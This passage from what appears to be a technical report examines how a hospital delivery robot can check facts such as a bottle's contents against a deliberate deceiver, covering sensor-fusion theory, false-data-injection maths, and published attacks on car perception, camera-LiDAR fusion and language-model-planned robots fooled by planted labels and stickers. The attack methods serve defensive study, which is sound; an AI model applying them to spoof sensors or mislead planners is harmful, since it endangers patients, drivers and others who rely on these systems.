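The middle condition matters most. It is a claim about what an attacker can do to bottles, doors and sensors in a particular building, so an engineer would have to support it by testing the sensors and inspecting the premises. Real sensors make mistakes, so "never" also has to be replaced with an error rate, and that rate will hold only for the kinds of tampering that someone has tried.

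For an institutional fact, C consists of records and people, so the same condition concerns who can issue an order, who can alter a record, and how quickly a cancellation reaches the robot.

The guarantee also covers only false acceptance. A robot that never delivered anything would satisfy it, so a hospital would still need to know how many genuine bottles the checker rejects.

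## How many independent sensors does it take to expose a false fact?

Sensors can expose a false fact only if at least one of them responds to the truth and is beyond the attacker's reach. If several sensors measure the same thing and an attacker can falsify q of them, the robot needs at least q + 1 to notice a contradiction and at least 2q + 1 to work out which readings to believe. Engineers derived these numbers for industrial systems such as reaction vessels and power grids. Only sensors that an attacker would have to falsify separately count toward these totals, and a robot may have few of them for any given fact.

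### Three estimates of one position

*Tolerating Failures of Continuous-Valued Sensors* (Marzullo, 1990) treats each reading as an interval. A thermometer that reads 20 degrees and is accurate to within half a degree gives the interval from 19.5 to 20.5. The intervals of two correct sensors must overlap, because both contain the true value. If a robot has n sensors and at most f of them are wrong, at least n − f intervals contain the true value, so any point in fewer than n − f intervals cannot be the true value. Marzullo's method finds the smallest and largest points that lie in at least n − f intervals and returns the interval between them.

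For example, suppose someone has swapped the plates on rooms 214 and 241, and the delivery robot stops at the door marked "214". On the hospital's map, room 214 is about 20 metres from the lift and room 241 is about 32.5 metres away. The robot has three estimates of its own distance from the lift.

| Source | Distance from the lift |
|---|---|
| Door plate, looked up on the map | 19 to 21 m |
| Wheel counters | 30 to 34 m |
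| Laser measurement to the end wall | 32 to 33 m |

If at most one source is wrong, the true distance lies in at least two of the intervals. Only the stretch from 32 to 33 metres lies in at least two, so the robot is outside room 241. The plate's interval lies entirely outside that stretch, so the plate is the false source.

The same swap is harder to identify if the wheels slip and their interval widens to 20.5 to 32.5 metres. Two stretches, 20.5 to 21 and 32 to 32.5, now lie in two intervals each, so the method returns everything from 20.5 to 32.5 metres. All three readings overlap that result, so the method cannot show which one is false, even though the plate and the laser contradict each other and one of them must be wrong.

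Marzullo proves that when one of three sensors is wrong, the combined range is never wider than the widest reading. This bound is weak if the false reading is very wide. Suppose two honest sensors report 30 to 32 and 32 to 34 metres, and a false one reports 0 to 60. The combined range is 30 to 34 metres, twice as wide as either honest reading. With a fourth sensor and still only one false reading, the combined range is never wider than the widest honest reading.

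All of this depends on the assumed number of errors. If an intruder also altered the wheel counters to report 19 to 22 metres, a robot that still allowed for only one error would conclude that it was 19 to 21 metres from the lift and identify the laser, its only accurate sensor, as faulty. Rushby (2002), *Formal Verification of Marzullo's Sensor Fusion Interval*, gives a machine-checked proof that the interval always contains the correct value if the assumption holds. Rushby generally prefers a later method by Schmid and Schossmaier, because small changes in the readings produce only small changes in its output.

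A robot that holds an interval instead of a single number also needs different safety rules. In Marzullo's example of a reaction vessel, the controller should inject a catalyst only if every pressure in the interval is high enough, but open the relief valve if any pressure in the interval is too high. Similarly, the delivery robot should set down the saline only if every position in its interval is at room 214, but brake if any distance in its interval would put a person too close.

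Marzullo's method covers quantities that vary continuously, and he leaves yes-or-no sensors, such as one that detects an open door, to later work. Whether bottle 3 contains saline is a yes-or-no question. The closest equivalent to his method for such questions is a majority vote, which gives the right answer if at least 2f + 1 sources answer separately and no more than f of them are wrong.

### Two states that explain the same readings

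Control engineers have extended this reasoning to systems that change over time and whose sensors measure different things. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, describe such a system by a list of numbers x, called its state, which might include a robot's position and speed. The state changes by a known rule, and p sensors report on it:

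x(t+1) = A x(t)

y(t) = C x(t) + e(t)

The matrix A describes how the system moves, and C describes what each sensor measures. The entry of e(t) for an uncompromised sensor is always zero, while the entry for a compromised sensor can be any number. The attacker controls at most q sensors and keeps the same ones throughout.

No method can recover the state if two different states could each explain all the readings with at most q compromised sensors. The two storerooms with identical readings fail for the same reason, except that Fawzi and colleagues add a limit on what the attacker can reach. With that limit they can calculate how many sensors are enough. Let z be the difference between two possible states. Recovery is possible if and only if every such difference shows up on more than 2q sensors during the T steps of observation:

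|supp(Cz) ∪ supp(CAz) ∪ … ∪ supp(CA^(T−1)z)| > 2q for every z ≠ 0

Here supp lists the sensors whose readings the difference changes, and the vertical bars count them.

To see why the limit is 2q, suppose the attacker can falsify two sensors, and only four sensors give different readings in states P and Q. If the true state is P, the attacker can make sensors 1 and 2 report the values for Q, while sensors 3 and 4 correctly report P. If the true state is Q, the attacker can make sensors 3 and 4 report the values for P, while sensors 1 and 2 correctly report Q. The robot gets the same readings in both cases, so it can't tell which state is true. With a fifth sensor that distinguished P from Q, it could, because at least three of the five would be correct.

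To tolerate q compromised sensors, the sensors that remain after removing any 2q must still be enough to determine the state. The survey *Sparsity in control problems* (2026) presents this as the standard condition, known as sparse observability. Fewer than half the sensors may therefore be compromised. Fawzi and colleagues show that almost all linear systems can tolerate the maximum this allows, which is one compromised sensor out of three or four, or two out of five.

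"Almost all" refers to matrices chosen without any special structure, so that every sensor responds, at least indirectly, to every part of the state. A robot's sensors are more specialized, and most of them don't respond to what is in bottle 3. If only the camera and a scale respond to it, the robot cannot correct even one false reading, however many other sensors it carries.

Watching for longer doesn't make up for having too few independent sensors. In a moving system, a few readings of position reveal speed, so repeated readings can replace some missing sensors. Fawzi and colleagues show that this benefit stops growing once the number of time steps equals the number of variables in the state. A bottle standing on a shelf doesn't change, so a second look adds nothing to the first.

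Protecting sensors can help more than adding them. *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems* (2025), a review, describes an algorithm that selects which sensors to protect so that an attacker needs more resources. A single sensor is enough to expose a false fact if its reading settles the matter and the attacker cannot reach it, even if every other reading is false.

These results assume a linear system, noise-free readings and a fixed set of attacked sensors. Fawzi and colleagues justify the last assumption by noting that taking over a sensor usually takes much longer than estimating the state. But a false label doesn't take over the camera, which still records the corridor correctly a minute later, so the robot would have to count sources separately for each fact. Marzullo considers sensors that fail and then recover, and requires the robot to collect its readings within a period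 short enough to limit the total number of failures.

### Noticing tampering without recovering the truth

Two sensors are enough to show that a reading is false, but not which one. If the label reads "saline" and the scale shows the wrong weight for saline, either the label is false or something is wrong with the scale.

Lee, Shim and Eun (2018), in *On Redundant Observability*, make this precise. Tampering escapes detection only if the altered readings are exactly what some other state would produce honestly. To detect any q false readings, the robot therefore needs every difference between two states to show up on more than q sensors. To correct them, it needs every difference to show up on more than 2q. The same set of sensors can thus detect twice as many false readings as it can correct. Applied to sensors that all measure one quantity, their result gives these limits:

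| Sensors measuring the same quantity | False readings the robot can always detect | False readings it can always correct |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 |

For some facts, the robot only needs to detect an error. If the scale reading doesn't match the label, the robot can leave the bottle for a pharmacist without knowing what is in it. But a robot driving down a ward needs to know where it is, because even a safe stop depends on what is around it.

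Real sensors are noisy, and Lee and colleagues show that an attacker can hide a small falsehood within the noise. They also prove that if the readings pass the check, the error in the estimated state is at most a fixed multiple of the noise. An attacker might therefore shift the robot's estimate of a position by only a few centimetres. The bound helps less with identifying the bottle, because an identification is either right or wrong. Many disinfectants are mostly water, and if a bottle of one differs in weight from a bottle of saline by less than the scale's error, the reading fits both.

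### False readings that agree with one another

A common way to look for bad data is to fit a single explanation to all the readings and measure what is left over. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed how an attacker can pass this test. A control centre estimates the state x of a power grid from a list of meter readings z, using the model

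z = Hx + e

where H describes how each meter responds to the state and e is ordinary measurement error. The control centre calculates the best-fitting state, x̂, and raises an alarm if the leftover part, called the residual, is larger than a threshold τ. The readings pass if

‖z − Hx̂‖ ≤ τ

Suppose the attacker wants to shift the estimate by c and adds a = Hc to the readings. The fitting procedure is linear and returns c when given Hc, so the new estimate is x̂ + c. The new residual is

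‖(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c)‖ = ‖z − Hx̂‖ ≤ τ

The two Hc terms cancel, so if the original readings passed, the altered ones pass too, for any c the attacker chooses. The altered readings agree with the system's equations because a different, possible state would produce them.

Let x be the robot's distance in metres from the lift in the 60-metre corridor. The plate and the wheel counters both give x, and the laser gives the distance to the end wall, 60 − x. To make the robot believe it is 12 metres farther along, an attacker would have to add 12 to the first two readings and subtract 12 from the third. All three would then agree as well as before. If the attacker could alter only two, the readings would contradict each other.

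In general, with m meters and n unknown quantities, an attacker who controls any m − n + 1 meters can always construct undetectable false data. For the corridor that means all three. A power grid is much more exposed, because each meter depends on only a few of the unknowns. Liu, Ning and Reiter simulated attacks on standard test grids, the largest of which had 1,122 meters. Four meters were enough at the weakest points, and in most cases the attacker needed only ten to introduce a chosen error into one chosen quantity in the largest grid. Attackers who could use only randomly selected meters needed about 30% to 70% of all the meters for a reasonable chance of success. Safety therefore depends much less on the total number of sensors than on how many of them respond to the particular fact the attacker wants to change.

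Liu, Ning and Reiter acknowledge that the attacker must know H, which power companies normally keep secret, and must be able to alter the meters or their readings. Their experiments were also simulations with a simplified linear model. But some nonlinear systems have the same weakness. *Detection of Sensor Attack and Resilient State Estimation* (2018) describes a class of them in which false readings that match another genuine state leave no residual unless there is enough redundancy.

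For the saline bottle, the equivalent of H is the look and weight of a genuine bottle. Neither is secret, and anyone who can pick up a genuine bottle can weigh it and fill another to match.

### Weighing the bottle

A scale can't prove what is in a bottle, but it can change how likely a swap is. The following figures are invented to illustrate the calculation. Suppose that 1% of the bottles labelled as saline contain something else. The robot weighs each bottle and compares the result with the weight of a genuine one. Honest bottles pass 95% of the time and swapped bottles pass 10% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a bottle is swapped after it passes is

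P(swap | pass) = (0.10 × 0.01) / (0.10 × 0.01 + 0.95 × 0.99) ≈ 0.001

and after it fails

P(swap | fail) = (0.90 × 0.01) / (0.90 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 0.15

A pass lowers the chance of a swap from 1% to about 0.1%, and a failure raises it to about 15%.

| Out of 10,000 bottles | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 9,405 | 495 | 9,900 |
| Swapped | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Total | 9,415 | 585 | 10,000 |

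The check catches 90 of the 100 swapped bottles, but it also rejects 495 of the 9,900 unswapped ones, so about 85% of its alarms are false. This share is high mainly because swaps are rare. Even a 5% error rate on the unswapped bottles produces far more false alarms than there are swapped bottles.

Now suppose the attacker weighs a genuine bottle and fills the false one to match. Swapped bottles then pass 95% of the time, just as honest ones do, and

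P(swap | pass) = (0.95 × 0.01) / (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.95 × 0.99) = 0.01

If every swapped bottle is filled to match the expected weight, the chance of a swap stays at 1% whether the bottle passes or fails the weight check. The scale still works, but its reading no longer depends on what is in the bottle. If only half of the swapped bottles were filled to match, a pass would lower the chance to about 0.6%.

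A second check can lower the chance further, but how far depends on the first. The probability that a swapped bottle passes both is

P(both pass | swap) = P(first passes | swap) × P(second passes | swap, first passes)

Suppose the second check, perhaps an inspection of the seal, has the same error rates as the scale, and its errors are independent of the scale's. A swapped bottle then passes both checks only 1% of the time, and two passes lower the chance of a swap to about 0.01%. If the robot instead weighs the bottle twice on the same scale, a swapped bottle that passed once will almost certainly pass again, so the second pass adds almost no evidence.

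A second look at the label adds nothing for the same reason. The 1% already refers to bottles labelled as saline, and a second camera, like the first, will read "saline" on nearly all of them, swapped or not.

### What makes two sensors independent

In ordinary engineering, two sensors are independent if a fault in one doesn't make a fault in the other more likely. Against an attacker, they are independent only if falsifying one still leaves separate work to do to falsify the other. Two cameras from different factories can meet the first standard and fail the second, because they will rarely break on the same day but one false label produces a false reading from both.

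Sensors help most when they measure different physical quantities. Ten infrared distance sensors of the same type may all misread in the same bright light, whereas a camera and a scale respond to different properties of a bottle. The second sensor can measure the quantity of interest indirectly. Marzullo points out that a controller can calculate a gas's temperature from a pressure reading, using the law that relates the two. This calculation adds its own assumptions, though, and Marzullo warns that independent sensors may be difficult to find.

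An attacker with enough access can falsify several sensors, even if they measure different things. A visitor to the storeroom can change a label but not the scale's electronics. An intruder on the robot's internal network, like the one in Dorzhiev's experiment with false distance readings, might be able to alter the messages from the camera, the scale and the wheels with the same login. Against that intruder, the three sensors count as one. A hospital therefore has to count its independent sensors separately for each kind of attacker it expects.

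Readings from separate sensors can also depend on the same information if the robot needs it to interpret them. In the corridor example, the robot uses the hospital's map to turn both the plate and the laser measurement into a distance from the lift, so someone who can edit the map can shift both. A scale has a similar problem, because the robot must know what the bottle should weigh. If it looks that up from the product code on the label, an attacker can choose a label whose product weighs the same as the false bottle. The comparison is safer if the expected weight comes from the nurse's order, because changing the label then doesn't change the expected weight.

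| Source added to a camera reading the label | What it shares with the camera | Extra work for someone who has already changed the label |
|---|---|---|
| A second camera | The label | None |
| A second vision-language model | The label and the photograph | None |
| The product code on a genuine label moved from another bottle | The label | None |
| A scale, with the expected weight taken from the label | The label's claim about the product | Choose a product of the right weight |
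| A scale, with the expected weight taken from the order | Possibly the robot's network | Match the weight of the ordered product |
| A test of the liquid | Possibly the robot's network | Falsify the test or use a liquid that passes it |

As with the agreement check on web agents, a second vision-language model can still catch reading errors, such as the first model misreading a smudged label.

A robot can use its own commands as an extra source for some facts. Marzullo describes a train-control program that calculates where the train should be from its starting point and the commands it has received, and uses this to detect faulty track sensors. A delivery robot could estimate how far it has travelled in the same way, and a visitor could not alter the estimate by swapping two door plates. The estimate would become less accurate as the wheels slipped, and it could not be used to check facts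 about the bottle.

### The trouble with a fixed prior

The 1% in the bottle example is a prior, the probability of a swap assigned before the check, and the result depends heavily on it. If 20% of the labelled bottles were swapped, a bottle that passed the same check would still have about a 2.6% chance of being swapped, more than twice the original 1%. If only one bottle in 10,000 were swapped, a failed check would raise the chance to just under 0.2%, and staff might reasonably stop investigating alarms.

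A hospital could estimate the prior for accidental mislabeling from its records, since the rate probably changes slowly. Deliberate tampering doesn't happen at a steady rate. Someone who wants to harm the patient in room 214 will tamper with the bottle most likely to go there, so the chance that this bottle has been tampered with may be close to 100% on the day of the attack, even if the average across the storeroom is far below 1%. The attacker can also adapt to the check by waiting until the scale is out of service or filling the bottle to the right weight.

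Fawzi and colleagues reject probability models for attacks on similar grounds. Designers of ordinary control systems assume that disturbances follow a known distribution or stay within known bounds, but neither assumption is justified when an attacker chooses the disturbances. Their own method assumes only that the attacker controls a limited number of sensors, which may report anything. They also describe earlier work that treats the contest as a game in which a jammer tries to raise a cost that the controller tries to lower. Its results cover only systems with a single state variable.

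The 10% pass rate for swapped bottles has the same weakness as the prior. A hospital might measure it by weighing bottles that staff had mislabelled by accident. Someone swapping a bottle deliberately could choose the contents to fool the scale, so the pass rate for deliberate swaps could be anything up to 95%. To estimate that rate, the hospital would have to ask someone who knows how the check works to fill a bottle with a harmless liquid and try to get it past the scale.

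## Which scene facts can other sensors check, and how well has this worked?

A scale can help check a bottle but not a corridor closure, so a hospital has to choose checks for each fact separately. The table below covers the three hospital cases and three others: a box that a note describes as empty, a hotplate with a sign reading "cool", and a doctor's order for the patient in room 214. "Corridor closed" has two rows because an obstacle and an order from the facilities department need different checks.

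| Scene fact | What could corroborate it | What would defeat the check | Can a sensor read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle 3 contains saline | Weight, ultrasound or spectroscopy; a pharmacist's test; a dispensing cabinet's record | A liquid that matches saline on the chosen test; a swap after the cabinet released the bottle | Yes, with the right instrument |
| This door leads to room 214 | The robot's position on a stored map; the door's electronic lock; a nurse | An edited map or a false position | Partly. Sensors give the position, but the hospital assigns the number |
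| Something is blocking the corridor | LiDAR or a depth camera; a second look from closer up | A paper screen that reflects laser light like a wall; false laser pulses | Yes |
| The facilities department has closed the corridor | The department's current list of closures; a call to the department | A forged or outdated entry | No |
| The box is empty | Weighing, shaking or opening it | Contents too light or too well padded for the test | Yes |
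| The hotplate is cool | A thermal camera; a contact thermometer | Shiny metal, which mostly reflects heat radiation from its surroundings; a cool cover | Yes |
| The doctor ordered saline for the patient in room 214 | The prescription record; the doctor; the ward nurse | Records that repeat the same mistake | No |

Spectroscopy measures how a material absorbs or scatters light of different wavelengths. Alcohol has a distinctive pattern, so an instrument could probably identify an alcohol-based disinfectant through a clear bottle. A disinfectant that is nearly all water would be much harder to tell from saline.

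Most of the evidence on how such checks perform against a deliberate attacker comes from cars.

### Projected signs

In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) attacked two commercial driver-assistance systems with "phantoms", flat images that the systems treat as real objects. When they projected a picture of a pedestrian onto the road, Tesla's Autopilot braked. When they showed a stop sign for an eighth of a second in an advertisement on a digital billboard, Autopilot stopped the car in the middle of the road. The Mobileye 630, which warns the driver, gave false notifications.

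The Tesla braked even though its radar and other sensors had not detected the projected object. Nassi and colleagues attribute this to a "better safe than sorry" policy. If a car brakes whenever any one sensor reports an obstacle, an attacker can invent an obstacle by fooling one sensor but has to fool all of them to hide a real one. If the car brakes only when every sensor agrees, the attacker has to fool all of them to invent an obstacle but only one to hide a real one. The first rule makes sense for braking, but a hospital would want the second for deliveries, so that the robot sets down the bottle only if every check supports the label.

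As a countermeasure, Nassi and colleagues trained four small neural networks to judge whether a detected object was real. Each network used a different property of the object: its reflected light, surroundings, surface or apparent depth. Together they achieved a true-positive rate of 99.4% with no false positives. All four use the same camera, so they don't check the object with a second sensor. They work because a projection differs from a real object in several ways, and an attacker would have to correct each one.

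These networks test whether an object is physically there, so they would have little to detect in a false closure sign that a visitor prints and tapes to a ward door. The paper has ordinary depth and texture, reflects light as genuine notices do, and hangs where such notices usually hang.

Later attacks also used print. *bAdvertisement* (2022) describes hiding a road sign in a printed advertisement, which works because commercial systems don't check a sign's color and surroundings. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) tested false signs on commercial cars, driving each car past ten times per scenario. The cars displayed the false speed limit or "Children Crossing" warning 97% of the time overall. The tests took place on a sunny afternoon and measured only whether the car recognized the sign, not how it drove afterwards.

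A car could also check each sign against a record. *MobilBye* (2019) suggests a database of genuine signs, compiled through a navigation app, but acknowledges that it would be vulnerable to hacking and false satellite positions. This check suits a hospital better, because the hospital issues its own closure orders and can keep an authoritative list of them, and its robots can estimate their positions indoors without satellites. A robot could use the list to detect the visitor's sign even if the sign were a perfect copy.

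### Camera and LiDAR together

Self-driving cars commonly combine cameras with LiDAR, an approach called sensor fusion. Many researchers have recommended fusion as a defence on the assumption that an attacker cannot fool every sensor at once. Cao, Wang and colleagues tested this assumption in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021). A sticker barely affects LiDAR because it changes an object's color but not its shape, whereas a change in shape affects both sensors. The researchers therefore used a computer search to adjust the surface shape of ordinary objects, such as a traffic cone, until the detection software missed them. The altered cone looked slightly worn or broken.

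The altered objects fooled the fusion software from two open-source driving systems, Baidu Apollo and Autoware.AI, in more than 91% of tests on recorded driving scenes. After the researchers 3D-printed the objects, a LiDAR mounted on a vehicle missed the printed object in 107 of 108 frames. In a miniature test, both sensors missed it at 85% to 90% of 20 random positions. In a driving simulator, a car running Apollo hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and never hit a normal one.

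The researchers had full knowledge of the software they were attacking. Against other fusion software, the same objects worked about 75% of the time. An emergency brake based on radar or ultrasound might have stopped the car. Cao and colleagues respond that such brakes failed to prevent 60% of crashes in one study, and that a car that stops suddenly might still be hit from behind.

Camera and LiDAR measure different physical quantities, but both depend on the object's shape, so a single change to that shape defeated both. The LiDAR still received reflections from the cone, but the software did not recognize them as an obstacle.

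In *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021) considered a weaker attacker, who can send false laser pulses to the LiDAR but cannot affect the camera or the car's software. In their first test, the attacker created a fake car without regard to what the camera could see. Combining the camera and LiDAR data worked well against this, and for some algorithms the attack succeeded less than 1% of the time. This is good evidence that a second sensor can defeat an attacker who falsifies only the first.

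They then exploited the fact that a picture shows a car's direction but not its exact distance. The car could be anywhere in a frustum, a region that starts at the camera and widens with distance, and false laser points anywhere in that region are consistent with the picture. An attacker who knows roughly where a real car is can therefore make it seem nearer or farther away, or hide it. The researchers tested eight algorithms, five of which used fusion, in over 75 million attack scenarios. All eight were vulnerable, and existing defences against false laser pulses did not detect the attack.

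Two sensors can therefore corroborate only the part of a fact that both respond to. In the storeroom, a camera might identify a half-litre bottle of saline, and a scale might confirm that it weighs about half a kilogram. Together they support the conclusion that the bottle is full of a watery liquid. Neither provides separate evidence about what is dissolved in the water.

Researchers have continued to find attacks on sensor fusion. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a review of 48 studies from 2019 to 2025, describes an attack by Zhu and colleagues that uses physical objects to interfere with camera, LiDAR and radar at the same time. Another survey, *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), lists a 2025 attack called DejaVu that misaligns the sensors' data in time.

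Khan and colleagues found that most of the studies attacked one sensor at a time, and that some recommended fusion as a defence without testing it. They also found a lack of defences that check whether sensors agree. The absence of such a check let false distance readings through in Dorzhiev's simulated robot. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tests eight attacks on the camera and three on the radar, but still never attacks both sensors at once, so one sensor's readings are always untampered.

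Khan and colleagues limited their review to road vehicles because other robots often have different and simpler sensors. The hospital robot is probably also worse off than a car because cameras, LiDAR and radar can all detect a large object in the road, but none of them can tell saline from a clear disinfectant in a closed bottle.

### Weighing, shaking and touching

Several recent robots check a container's contents by handling it.

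| System | What the robot has to find out | How it checks | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *PanoTac* (2026) | Whether an opaque bottle holds salt or is nearly empty | Lifts it and senses the load through touch | A weak weight signal may have blurred the choice between pouring and discarding |
| *META-Robot* (2026) | Which of three identical bottles is empty, half full or full | Lifts each one and estimates its weight from the effort in the arm's joints | High accuracy, according to its developers |
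| *PolyUMI* (2026) | Whether a closed box holds gears, thin screws or thick screws | Shakes it and listens | Sound did much better than vision or touch |
| *UltraTac* (2025) | Whether a container holds air, water or oil | Touches it with a sensor that also uses ultrasound | The robot put all nine test containers in the right places |
| *Multimodal Behaviour Trees for Robotic Laboratory Task Automation* (2025) | Whether a vial's cap is tight | Combines force and touch | Force alone was 94% accurate and touch alone 76%; the capping skill reached 100% with both |

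The method in *META-Robot* needs no scale. The robot measures the effort τ in its joints and uses a matrix J, which describes the arm's geometry, to estimate the force F at the gripper:

τ ≈ JᵀF

It then subtracts the reading for an empty gripper from the reading with the bottle:

load = |F · n| (with the bottle) − |F · n| (empty)

Here n is the direction perpendicular to the table. In principle, a delivery robot whose arm measures joint effort could weigh a bottle this way while picking it up, with little extra work.

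These results show that handling can reveal hidden facts, but none of the experiments included someone trying to fool the robot. In most, the robot started with no information about the contents, whereas a false label would have given it wrong information. *UltraTac* comes closest to the mislabelled bottle. Each container had one of three surface patterns, and each pattern appeared on containers of air, water and oil, so the robot could not infer the contents from the outside. But the patterns did not suggest the wrong contents, and the robot had no reason to trust them. Telling water from oil may also be much easier than telling saline from a watery disinfectant.

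*PanoTac* trained a robot on 40 demonstrations of pouring and discarding, using half a bottle of salt that weighed about 150 grams. The paper suggests that when the weight signal was weak, the learned controller may have averaged the two actions instead of choosing one. A robot that weighed a suspicious bottle would therefore need to turn the reading into a definite choice, because a controller given the reading directly might do something between delivering the bottle and withholding it.

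The vial experiment gives the best numbers on combining two imperfect senses. When the touch model was wrong, it usually classified a loose cap as tight, which is the more dangerous mistake. The robot gave the two models different weights, so the more accurate force model could correct the touch model. This works well for ordinary errors, but if a robot relies heavily on one sensor, an attacker may need to fool only that sensor.

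A robot also has to decide when to check. For *ROMA*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to choose which object to handle, what to do with it and which sense to use, and to stop once it had enough evidence. The robot can lift, press, shake, rotate, squeeze or collide with an object. The training data cover nearly 2,000 everyday objects, and the tests include objects the model had not encountered. Feng and colleagues report that the system solved long sequences of checks that many existing models struggled with.

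The system looks for missing information. A robot that reads "saline" on a clear label may treat the bottle's contents as known and never pick it up to check. To catch a deliberate swap, the robot would also need to check facts that appear settled. Feng and colleagues did not test false labels, so it is unclear how often their model would make such checks.

### The cost of looking more closely

A robot can sometimes learn more by moving the camera or turning the object, which might reveal a broken seal or the edge of an older label under the new one. *RoboQuest* (2026), a benchmark for robots that search and inspect, includes cubes with hidden properties spread over their faces. Seeing only some faces can be enough to reject a cube but not to confirm it. Similarly, a broken seal is good reason to reject the bottle, but an intact front label does little to confirm its contents.

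In another *RoboQuest* task, each mug or bowl has a label on its underside and loose balls inside. Lifting or tilting the vessel to read the label spills the balls, and the robot then has to put them back in the right vessel. Checks on real objects can do lasting damage. The review *Active Visual Perception* (2025) recommends handling an object for information only when moving the camera cannot safely provide it and the information justifies disturbing the scene.

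Opening a container is the most direct way to examine its contents. *Designing for Error Recovery in Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) describes robots that sort hazardous material in gloveboxes, which are sealed work chambers. Nobody knows exactly what is in a sealed canister until the robot opens and empties it, which is part of the job. But opening a bottle of sterile saline to test it may make it unusable. Testing another bottle from the same batch would leave this one sterile but would not detect a swap that affected only this one.

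### Comparing perception with a map

Language-model planners also increasingly check their plans or their view of the scene. *Playful Agentic Robot Learning* (2026) uses a second language-model query to look for contradictions between a robot's plan and the scene, such as an instruction to open a drawer that is already open. This query receives the same camera image as the planner, so it can catch the planner's misreading of the image but not a false saline label.

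*PackLab* (2026) describes a packing robot that scans the container after placing each object and replans if the result differs substantially from its prediction. The new scan can reveal that an object slipped or landed in the wrong place, but not what is inside an object that landed as expected.

A planner can also keep more than one possibility open. In *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding* (2026), a robot has to put a hardback on a shelf, but the camera image makes it look as if the gripper is already holding the book. With a planner that trusted the image, the robot drove to the shelf and tried to put down a book it did not have. The paper's planner kept both possibilities and produced a plan that would work either way, which included going to the book and picking it up. It could do this because its perception model left some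 doubt, but a clear, correctly read label might leave very little.

A stored map can help check what a robot sees only if the false information has not already reached the map. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) describes an attack on household robots in which someone puts a sticker bearing an object's name on a table, chair or floor. The robot's vision model mistakes the marked spot for the named object, and the robot stores the mistake in its three-dimensional map, which its software reads on every later cycle. Comparing the camera view with this map would not reveal the mistake, because the sticker caused the same error in both. The same could happen with a delivery robot that learned room numbers by reading door plates. A map from the hospital's building records would provide separate evidence, unless someone had updated it from the robot's observations.

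Recent surveys recommend more such comparisons. *From bits to atoms* (2026) lists checks between viewpoints and against maps among the defences. *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (2026) advises comparing the camera, LiDAR, map and sensors that track the robot's own movement before using an observation, and treating text in the scene as untrusted unless the task and policy support it. These are recommendations, and the tests of the planners described above included only ordinary mistakes, not a deceiver who knew about the checks.

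### Challenging a sensor

A robot can also test a sensor by changing something and checking for the expected response. PyCRA (2015) does this with active sensors, which send out a signal and measure what comes back. *Attack Resilience and Recovery using Physical Challenge Response Authentication for Active Sensors* (Shoukry, Martin and colleagues, 2016) presents an extended version.

The sensor briefly stops transmitting at random moments. A genuine reflection should stop too, after a short delay, so if the receiver still detects a signal after that, someone else may be transmitting. The check needs no second sensor because it relies on the attacker not knowing when the next pause will come.

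An attacker who reacts quickly enough can still get through. As *Sampling Race* points out, a digital system measures the incoming signal only at intervals. Suppose the sensor stops transmitting at time t₀ and takes its next measurement at t₁. An attacker who needs time r to notice the silence and stop transmitting escapes detection if

r < t₁ − t₀

Measuring more often gives the attacker less time, but the receiver must still wait briefly for the genuine signal to fade. Longer or more frequent silences make an attack easier to detect but leave the robot without readings, which is dangerous if it is moving.

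Giechaskiel and Rasmussen (2019), in *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses*, explain why ordinary authentication does not solve this problem. A sensor converts a physical quantity into an electrical one, and nothing can authenticate that conversion. A digital signature protects a reading only after the sensor has produced it. A challenge gives some evidence about the conversion by testing whether the reading responds as it should.

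PyCRA tests whether a reading comes from the sensor's own signal, so it could expose false laser pulses that make a clear corridor look blocked. But a paper screen placed across the corridor would pass the test, because it would reflect the sensor's signal. The test can't check a label, because the robot reads labels with an ordinary camera, which doesn't send out a signal.

Hospitals could extend the idea to some other scene facts. For example, the building's control system could flash a lamp above room 214 in a random pattern, and the robot could check whether the lamp at the door in front of it was flashing the same pattern. If an attacker had swapped the number plates, the lamps would still be in their original places, so the robot would notice that it was at room 241. To fool the robot, the attacker would also have to change the wiring or the control system's record of which lamp belonged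 to which room.

Shaking or weighing the bottle is a weaker challenge, because the attacker can prepare the response in advance. Choosing the test at random still helps a little. Suppose the robot has time for one of four tests, and the attacker's liquid would pass two of them. If the robot always runs a test that the liquid passes, the swap always goes undetected, but if it chooses at random, it misses the swap only half the time. Running all four tests would catch the swap every time, assuming the tests made no errors.

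### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have tested a planner on a physically mislabelled object while also giving it separate evidence about the object's contents. The car studies include deliberate attackers and several sensors, but the attackers mostly hide, move or invent obstacles. The handling studies include hidden contents but no attackers. The experiments with false signs and notes include attackers and language-model planners, but the only sensor is usually a camera.

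The research is also divided by subject. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, Karthick V B and colleagues, 2026) surveys attacks on a robot's reasoning and planning but excludes attacks on its perception. A false label involves both, because the robot reads it correctly and then relies on it to plan. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) covers perception, the target of 29 of the 58 attacks it records, and recommends that future studies report whether attacks work physically, on other robots and over long tasks.

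Without such an experiment, it is unclear how a planner would respond when a label and a scale disagree. A language model might correctly treat the wrong weight as a reason to stop. It might also dismiss the difference, for instance by attributing it to a partly used bottle or a scale that needs calibration. Liu and colleagues' experiments don't answer this question because they tested contradictions only among the false entries. The Tesla that braked for a projected pedestrian did so even though its other sensors did not detect one.

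## What should a robot do with a fact it cannot verify?

A robot may have no second sensor to check a fact, or it may have two that disagree. It still has to do something next, so its designers have to choose a policy in advance. The table compares four policies on the hospital cases.

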